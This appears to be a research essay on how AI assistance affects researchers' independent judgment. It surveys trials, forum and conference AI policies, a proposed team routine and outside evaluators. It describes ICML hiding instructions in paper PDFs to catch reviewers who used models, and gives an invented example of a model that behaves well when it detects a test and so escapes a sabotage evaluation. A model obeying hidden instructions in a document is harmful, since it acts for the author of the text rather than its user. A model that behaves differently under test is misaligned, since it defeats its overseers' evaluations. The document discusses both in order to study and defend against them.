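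Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then change their answer, had to click a button to see the advice, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
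| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced reliance on bad advice, but they did not make people more accurate overall. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people who saw its advice at once were right about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% for people using the forcing designs, who apparently rejected some good advice too. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the study does not show that deciding first works better than waiting.

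Even if accuracy stayed the same, a research community would benefit from fewer copied mistakes, because more people would be able to object. But the majority's view may not change. When the AI was wrong, 48% of people with forcing designs chose its answer and only 27% chose the right one, so the AI's answer would still have won a vote. Among people who worked without AI, 49% chose the right answer.

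Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking improved more with forcing designs on the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its substitute. When the AI was wrong, they got both right 11% of the time with forcing designs and 2% without. For people who enjoy such thinking less, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount on picking the ingredient alone.

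People did best against bad advice with the designs they trusted and liked least, though average ratings of trust and liking were only slightly lower and the differences were not significant. They also found the forcing designs more complex. Kewenig and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ghosh and colleagues on AI-generated plans, in which the method that most reduced overreliance was again not the one people found most helpful. Researchers who choose their own tools may therefore drop the ones that best protect their judgment.

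### Assistants that argue, question or object

A model can also show people conflicting answers and leave the choice to them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 507 people who were not experts in the topics, which included supersonic aircraft and mirror life. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and then chose again.

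In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer and participants could question it, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The contrast looks larger than it is because the debate group started much lower. After the discussions, the two groups were about nine points apart, and guessing would have given 50%. The single model also had to defend right and wrong answers equally often, while an ordinary model is usually meant to give the right one.

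Reading a debate did not clearly help people with a related question on the same topic. Carro and colleagues describe the rise in accuracy from 50.6% to 58.4% as transfer, but chance could easily explain it. A weighted vote among several judges gave the best result, with its accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. When weaker models acted as judges, debate brought no comparable gain in most settings, so alignment researchers can't assume it would improve a model grader.

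In earlier trials, short debates did not help, but debate worked better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. A researcher can usually read the disputed paper herself, which may be more useful than hearing two models argue about it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people advised by a single model were less likely to move towards its answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but they still did worse than the model did alone.

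*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that objected without knowing the answer. The researchers put 414 people into groups of three and asked each group to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member held some information that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. In two thirds of the groups, the assistant followed the discussion, summarized what people had said, prompted quiet members, and argued for another candidate when agreement came too quickly.

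All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with the model and 32.6% of groups without it, and discussions were about equally long with and without it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to everyone or to each member privately, but members revealed significantly more private information about the best candidate only when it wrote to everyone.

This makes the cause of the improvement uncertain. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with the model were much more likely to agree. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the last dissenting member rather than from better reasoning. Córdova and colleagues also did not test the objections separately from the summaries and prompts. An assistant that plays devil's advocate but increases agreement is useful for hiring, where a group must make one choice, but could be less useful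 for a research team that needs to preserve a minority view.

Questions may help people without giving them a position. Kewenig and colleagues cite a 2025 study of design work in which people took longer but felt more confident when the AI asked them questions than when it produced material for them to review. When asked questions, they also reflected more on the underlying problem than people without AI did, and found more practical solutions. In an earlier trial, questions about people's own first attempts made their ideas more varied.

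### The methods compared

| Method | User's own reasoning | Accuracy or quality of the work | Variety across users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting alone (Zhi and colleagues) | Less one-sided than with no chatbot; no clear gain in memory | Apparently better with 30 minutes, worse with 10 | Not measured |
| Contributing before drafting (Su and colleagues) | Faster at judging passages, no more accurate | Not measured | No change in spread |
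| Planning questions (Kewenig and colleagues) | Better memory of the topic; reasoning not measured | Slightly better | Not measured |
| Forcing designs (Buçinca and colleagues) | Less reliance on wrong advice | No change overall | Not measured |
| Debate (Carro and colleagues) | No clear gain on a related question | Better than before the debate | Not measured |
| Group facilitator (Córdova and colleagues) | Not measured for individuals | More groups right | More agreement within groups; not measured between them |

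No trial measured all three outcomes well. For a researcher with enough time, the case for starting alone is the strongest, because it takes little effort and gives her a record of her own view. If her deadline is an hour away, starting alone could make her work worse. Planning questions have the best evidence of improving the finished text, but they may do so mainly by improving the instructions the model receives.

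The largest gap in the evidence is about variety across users. Only one trial measured it, and that trial found no loss of variety with an ordinary chatbot, so it could not show whether a protective method would prevent such a loss. None of the trials reported how often different users made the same mistake, which matters more for research than how similar their essays are. It may be possible to count these shared mistakes from the existing records of the meal experiment.

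## Rules and routines for research groups

Journal editors, conference organizers and forum moderators have had to write rules for AI use with little evidence from trials on working researchers. Most of these rules concern who wrote the text. A few recent ones also concern who made the judgments behind it, and a small research group can adapt those.

### LessWrong and the author's testimony

LessWrong, where many alignment researchers publish, changed its rules on AI-assisted writing in March 2026. Under the earlier *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, established users were asked to spend at least one minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text, to include only what they had verified, and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, which announced the new rules, the moderators admit that the style condition amounted to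 a ban and that they had enforced it very inconsistently on existing users.

The new policy treats text as a model's output if a model wrote it, even if a person then edited it, or if a person wrote it and a model then substantially revised it. Authors must put such text in a labelled block that names the model. Code and text that a model only lightly edited are exempt. So is text that a person writes using facts or arguments from work with a model, as long as she does not borrow the model's wording. Software scores each post and rejects it if too much of the text outside the blocks appears to be AI-written.

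The moderators draw on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the user TsviBT. Someone who publishes a claim vouches for it. Readers can ask her why she believes it, and trust her more or less in future depending on whether she was right. If a model wrote the sentence, she may have to admit that she is less confident than it sounds. The moderators think heavy editing by a model carries the same risk, because small wording changes can alter a claim without the author noticing.

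TsviBT also gives an example about groups, in which David thinks badly of Alice because Bob and Carol each told him she is dishonest. If both heard it from Eve, David has only one source, and he would want to know that. Readers usually cannot trace a model's claims to a source, so several posts that repeat the same claim can look like a consensus.

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of models, objected in the comments. He often dictates a complete rough draft, has Gemini turn the recording into text in his style, and edits the result. He read the policy as requiring labels on several of his most widely read posts. He complained that it gave the same label to many kinds of assistance, with very different amounts of human effort, and that readers would take the label as a sign of careless AI text. He suggested that authors could instead indicate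 how much AI they had used, or state that they stood by a post as if they had written every word.

The moderators doubted that either suggestion would work. Readers of a post labeled half AI-written still can't tell which of the experiences it reports really happened. The moderators also did not trust authors to judge whether they endorsed every sentence, since even some well-regarded users had got this wrong. But they had no objection to Nanda's own posts, none of which had triggered their detector. Oliver Habryka, one of the moderators, said he had not been thinking of transcription when the policy was written, and that transcribed text needs no label if the later editing is light. He put the limit somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. Authors who are unsure can ask the moderators for an exemption.

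This reply mostly grants Nanda's point but leaves the published rule stricter than the moderators' practice. Nanda also has the better argument about independence, because someone who dictates a full draft has worked out her view before the model changes anything. Still, the moderators have some reason for distrust. Another user defended a similar method after noticing no points that the model had added or left out, but later reported that the cleaned-up transcripts were basically useless and that everything needed rewriting by hand, mainly because the dictation had not been detailed enough.

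### Automatic labels on the EA Forum

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, initially asked authors to disclose AI writing. Some disclosed help they did not need to mention, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had substantially edited and endorsed it. In July 2026 the moderators dropped the requirement. According to the *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, Pangram's detector now scans every post, and the site labels posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. They do not ban AI text, but they move low-quality posts off the front page.

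These labels require less work from authors than LessWrong's blocks do, and they do not rely on authors' honesty. But they show only roughly how much of a post a model wrote, not which parts, and they depend on one company's detector.

Neither forum's rules cover the uses that matter most for independent judgment. As one commenter on the EA Forum's policy pointed out, a person can accept a model's mistaken research and report it entirely in her own words, while another can check every claim in a draft that a model wrote, yet only the second person's text would get a label.

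### Journals, funders and conferences

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2026) examined 5,114 journals and found that 70% had adopted a policy on AI, usually one that requires authors to disclose its use. IOP Publishing, for example, encourages authors to be open about using generative AI in both research and drafting, according to Physics World, which it publishes.

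In a July 2025 notice, the NIH said it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicants' original ideas, and it limited each lead investigator to six applications a year. It has also barred its reviewers since 2023 from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Qian and colleagues' study of NIH proposals covered grants that started in 2025 or earlier, so it cannot show whether the July notice changed how researchers write.

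AI conferences have the most detailed rules, but these rules conflict with one another. The table covers ICLR, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and three tracks of the NeurIPS conference.

| Conference | Authors | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | Must disclose AI use for some tasks; disclosure is only recommended for others | May use AI, but must also submit their own original assessment |
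| ICML 2026 | Not covered by the reviewing policy | Either no AI, or AI only to understand papers and polish reviews |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Need not report help with editing | May not share papers with unapproved models |
| NeurIPS 2026, evaluations and datasets | Follow the main track | May not use AI at all |
| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | Must substantially write the paper themselves | May not use AI to write reviews |

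For its 2026 conference, ICLR (2025) required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* now requires authors to disclose when a model proposed or refined hypotheses, gave feedback on experiments or interpreted results. It only recommends disclosure for brainstorming, summarizing the literature, finding gaps in it and drafting parts of the paper. A researcher could therefore have a model pick her topic, summarize her sources and write her introduction without having to report it. This division treats summarizing and drafting as clerical work, although both can shape her conclusions.

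The reviewing rules address judgment more directly. ICLR reviewers who use a model must submit the assessment they wrote themselves, along with their prompts. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* treats a substantial mismatch between this assessment and the final review as misrepresentation. A reviewer could still read a model's opinion of a paper before writing her own assessment, unless the conference asks for that assessment before she opens the model.

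ICML lets some reviewers use a model to explain a concept or find related work, but not to summarize the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or suggest questions for the authors. It suggests that reviewers write down their overall judgment and three main reasons for it without the model, then use the model only to polish the text.

### How well people comply

To test compliance with its policy on language models, ICML hid instructions in each paper's PDF that told any model reading it to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 795 reviews by 506 people showed signs of model use, although all of these reviewers had agreed not to use a model. People checked every case by hand. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers.

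These reviews made up about 1% of all reviews at the conference. The share must be higher among reviewers who had agreed to avoid AI, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use it. The trap mainly caught reviewers who gave a model the PDF and pasted its answer. It would have missed someone who read a model's summary and then wrote her own review, although the model might have shaped her judgment just as much.

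The position paper track at NeurIPS relied on Pangram's detector to enforce its rule that people must substantially write their own papers. NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4% of the total, for breaking the rule, and the chairs said they would reject another 123 unless their authors provided evidence of their own work. The detector raised no false alarms when the chairs tried it on permitted uses such as copy-editing, but they tested only ten samples. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of such passages would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten. The chairs reduced the risk of wrongly rejecting a paper by doing so only when the detector flagged at least half of its passages, and usually at least 80%.

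The evidence the chairs asked for may be more useful to research groups than the detector. Authors had to show the draft from before they used AI, the draft from just after the model's largest edits, and the final paper, with an analysis showing that the model had added no new substance. The chairs expect such records to become normal. The records can show that a complete argument existed before the editing, but not whether the author got it from a chatbot in another window.

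Compliance at journals looks much worse. He and Bu found that signs of AI writing increased just as fast at journals with an AI policy as at those without one. Of some 75,000 papers published since 2023 that they analyzed more closely, only 76 disclosed using AI writing tools. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed*, about one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical signs of it.

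The study's title suggests that the policies were meant to reduce AI use, but most only asked authors to disclose it, so growth in use alone does not show that the policies failed. The low disclosure rate is stronger evidence, although some journals may not require authors to report light editing. Bu told The Scientist that researchers value the tools for overcoming language barriers and that current policies do not guide researchers strongly enough. In The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), the owner of an academic editing company says that many authors see AI help as something like plagiarism and try to hide it. The company has seen a surge in requests to remove signs of AI from texts.

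### What disclosure can achieve

An honest disclosure of AI use helps readers decide what to check. It could also help them recognize errors shared across papers, but only if it names both the model and the task. Suppose five papers reach the same conclusion, and four disclose that the same model selected and summarized the literature. A reader can then treat their agreement as weaker evidence than it seems. A statement that the authors "used AI tools to improve readability" would not let her do this.

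Authors disclose AI use after finishing the work. An author who reports that a model suggested her thesis still has the same thesis, and she may be no better able to defend it. If five authors relied on a summary that left out two failed replications, disclosing that they used it doesn't add the replications to their papers. Disclosure can help readers judge more accurately how independent researchers are, but making researchers more independent requires changing how they work.

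### A routine for a small team

The proposed routine below has six steps. Nobody has tested all six together, and "tested" in the table means only that there have been trials of something close to that step. The last column estimates the extra time for the five-person example that follows.

| Step | Harm it should reduce | Evidence | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a dated, private judgment before consulting a model or colleagues | Latent persuasion; copying colleagues | Tested on students and the public, with mixed results | 2 h 30 min |
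| Read a random sample of sources and raw transcripts unaided | Offloaded reading; shared omissions | Inferred from studies of memory and of model graders | 8 h 20 min |
| Keep the model's notes apart from one's own | Mistaking the model's view for one's own | Untested | 50 min |
| Assign different models, or none, to different members | Shared errors; homogenization | Inferred from studies of models' errors | 20 min |
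| Have one reviewer work without AI throughout | Shared errors; deskilling | Inferred from the statistics of shared error | 4 h |
| Measure agreement before and after discussion | False confidence in agreement | Untested as a safeguard | 1 h 30 min |

The private judgment should include an answer, a rough probability, the main reasons and what would change the researcher's mind. She sends it to a coordinator, who does not open it until everyone has finished, so nobody can quietly revise it later. Writing down a view may make her more reluctant to change it, as Jakesch and colleagues worried, but she should find changing it less embarrassing if it is private.

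For the reading step, a random number generator should choose the sample, because a model that picks the most relevant items will repeat its own omissions. Even a small random sample can help. In the review of ten papers on a blood-pressure drug, four drew on the same patient registry, and a researcher would need to read at least two of those four to notice the overlap. Her chance of reading at least two is one in three if she reads three of the ten papers at random, and about 74% if she reads five.

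A researcher can keep her own notes apart from a model's with just two files. One holds only what she wrote after reading a source, and the other holds the model's notes, labelled with the model and the request. Before she moves a claim from the second file to the first, she opens the source and writes the claim in her own words. This applies the idea of LessWrong's labelled blocks to private notes.

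Having reviewers use different models probably helps less than one might hope, because leading models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five equally accurate reviewers make estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their average is about as accurate as that of 1.7 independent reviewers. If using different models lowered the correlation to 0.4, the figure would rise to 1.9. If instead one reviewer worked without AI and her errors were unrelated to those of the other four, it would be about 2.3. That is a best case, since she has read the same literature as her colleagues, but it suggests that an unaided reviewer is a better safeguard than a mix of models. Reviewers should take turns in this role so that everyone regularly practices working without AI.

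To measure agreement, the coordinator records each person's answer before and after they use a model, and again after the discussion. Convergence is fine if people have exchanged good evidence, so anyone who changes her answer should name the evidence that changed it. Once the team learns which answers were right, it can use the records to count how often members made the same mistake, which it cannot tell from agreement alone.

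Better evidence on experts may come soon. NeurIPS designed a 2026 experiment that randomly assigns consenting reviewers to work unaided, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and structured guidance. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews, assess them without knowing which method the reviewer used. ICML also planned to compare its two policies by randomly assigning some reviewers to one or the other. If the organizers publish enough data, others could check whether reviewers who used the same model overlooked the same flaws.

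### Five researchers and one evaluation

Suppose a company has run 2,000 sessions to test whether a new model sabotages coding tasks. A model grader flagged no serious cases, and five researchers must judge whether the evaluation is good enough to support releasing the model.

Before seeing the grader's report, each researcher reads the test's design and a different random sample of 20 transcripts, then writes down how likely they think it is that the evaluation supports release. Four of them then study the report, each with a different company's model, while the fifth, E, reads it without AI. The numbers in the table are invented.

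| Researcher | Before the report | After the report | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with Claude | 80% | 85% | 60% |
| B, with GPT | 70% | 80% | 55% |
| C, with Gemini | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| D, with Kimi | 55% | 75% | 50% |
| E, without AI | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 62% | 72% | 51% |

The first column lets the team see that all four people moved in the same direction and that their range shrank from 25 points to 10. Without it, the team would see only that four people using four different models reached nearly the same answer. When the coordinator asks why they moved, each says that the grader found no sabotage, so all four are citing the same piece of evidence.

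E explains that in two of her transcripts, the model wrote that it was probably being tested before it behaved well. Nobody had told the grader to record such remarks. The others recheck their samples and find five more, for a total of seven in 100. The true share in all 2,000 sessions is probably between 3% and 14%, so the model may have behaved well partly because it detected the test. C adds that a quarter of the scenarios were nearly identical, which only her model had flagged. The team concludes that the evaluation does not yet support release and asks for a new run with more varied and realistic scenarios.

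E could just as easily have been wrong. If she had misread her two transcripts, the discussion should have raised her estimate instead of lowering everyone else's. The routine ensures that the team hears the unaided reviewer's reasons before it agrees, but it does not give her a veto.

If a problem appears in 2% of the 2,000 sessions, a random sample of 100 transcripts has an 87% chance of including at least one example. If it appears in only two sessions, the chance is about 10%. Reading the sample can therefore reveal fairly common problems that the grader overlooked, but the team still needs the grader to search for rare failures.

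The routine adds about 17.5 hours in total. Reading takes the most time, at five minutes for each of the 100 transcripts. The estimate also allows each person half an hour for the first judgment, ten minutes for separate notes and ten minutes for recording later answers. The coordinator spends another hour, and E needs four extra hours to work without a model. That comes to 2.5 hours for most members and 6.5 for E, excluding the coordinator's hour. These are guesses, and a team that tries the routine should replace them with its own figures.

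### When the routine is not worth its cost

Whether the routine is worth 17.5 hours depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a wrong conclusion would waste 500 hours of a team's later work, the routine saves time overall if it prevents one such mistake in every 28 uses. A mistake in the release of a dangerous model could do far more harm. But if a mistake would take only five hours to fix, the full routine wastes time even if it always works.

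Researchers do not need this routine for formatting references, correcting grammar, translating a finished text, or writing code whose results they can quickly test. It also makes little sense for early exploration, when they are collecting possibilities and will discard most of them later. At that stage, they can get much of the benefit by spending a few minutes writing down their own ideas before asking a model.

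Starting without AI is harder when work is urgent. In the trial by Zhi and colleagues, people with only ten minutes did worse when they had to start without the chatbot. A team that must respond to an incident within an hour should probably use whatever model helps most, then go through the steps afterwards, before publishing an explanation. A team of two may have nobody to spare for working without AI, but its members could take turns writing the first judgment unaided and reading the raw material.

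### Outside evaluators

A team cannot easily see assumptions that all its members share, so companies also bring in outsiders. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and narrower publishing rights.

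OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

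These arrangements address problems that no internal routine can solve. Outsiders do not depend on the company for promotion, have less reason to want a release, and can tell the public when they disagree. They may also ask for material that staff would not have looked at. For example, Anthropic's staff found a set of transcripts they had missed when they were collecting transcripts for METR.

An evaluator can be independent as an organization and still make the same errors as the company it evaluates. If METR's staff and a company's staff both start from transcripts that the same grader selected, neither will see a problem that the grader missed. Using graders from two different companies would only partly solve this. METR also works with Anthropic and OpenAI, so a weakness in its methods could affect assessments of both companies' models.

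A company could measure this overlap by planting known problems in a set of transcripts and having its own team and the outside evaluator review them separately. Suppose there are 50 problems and each reviewer misses ten. If their errors are unrelated, they should have about two misses in common. If they have seven in common, the outside evaluator has caught only three of the ten problems the company missed, and readers of the two reports should give less weight to their agreement.

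Evaluators are most likely to make different errors if they use different methods. Goodfire's work on models' internals could reveal a problem that leaves no sign in a transcript, though such methods also have blind spots. An outside team that reads even 100 random transcripts without a model's help may add more than another organization that runs the same tests with the same graders.
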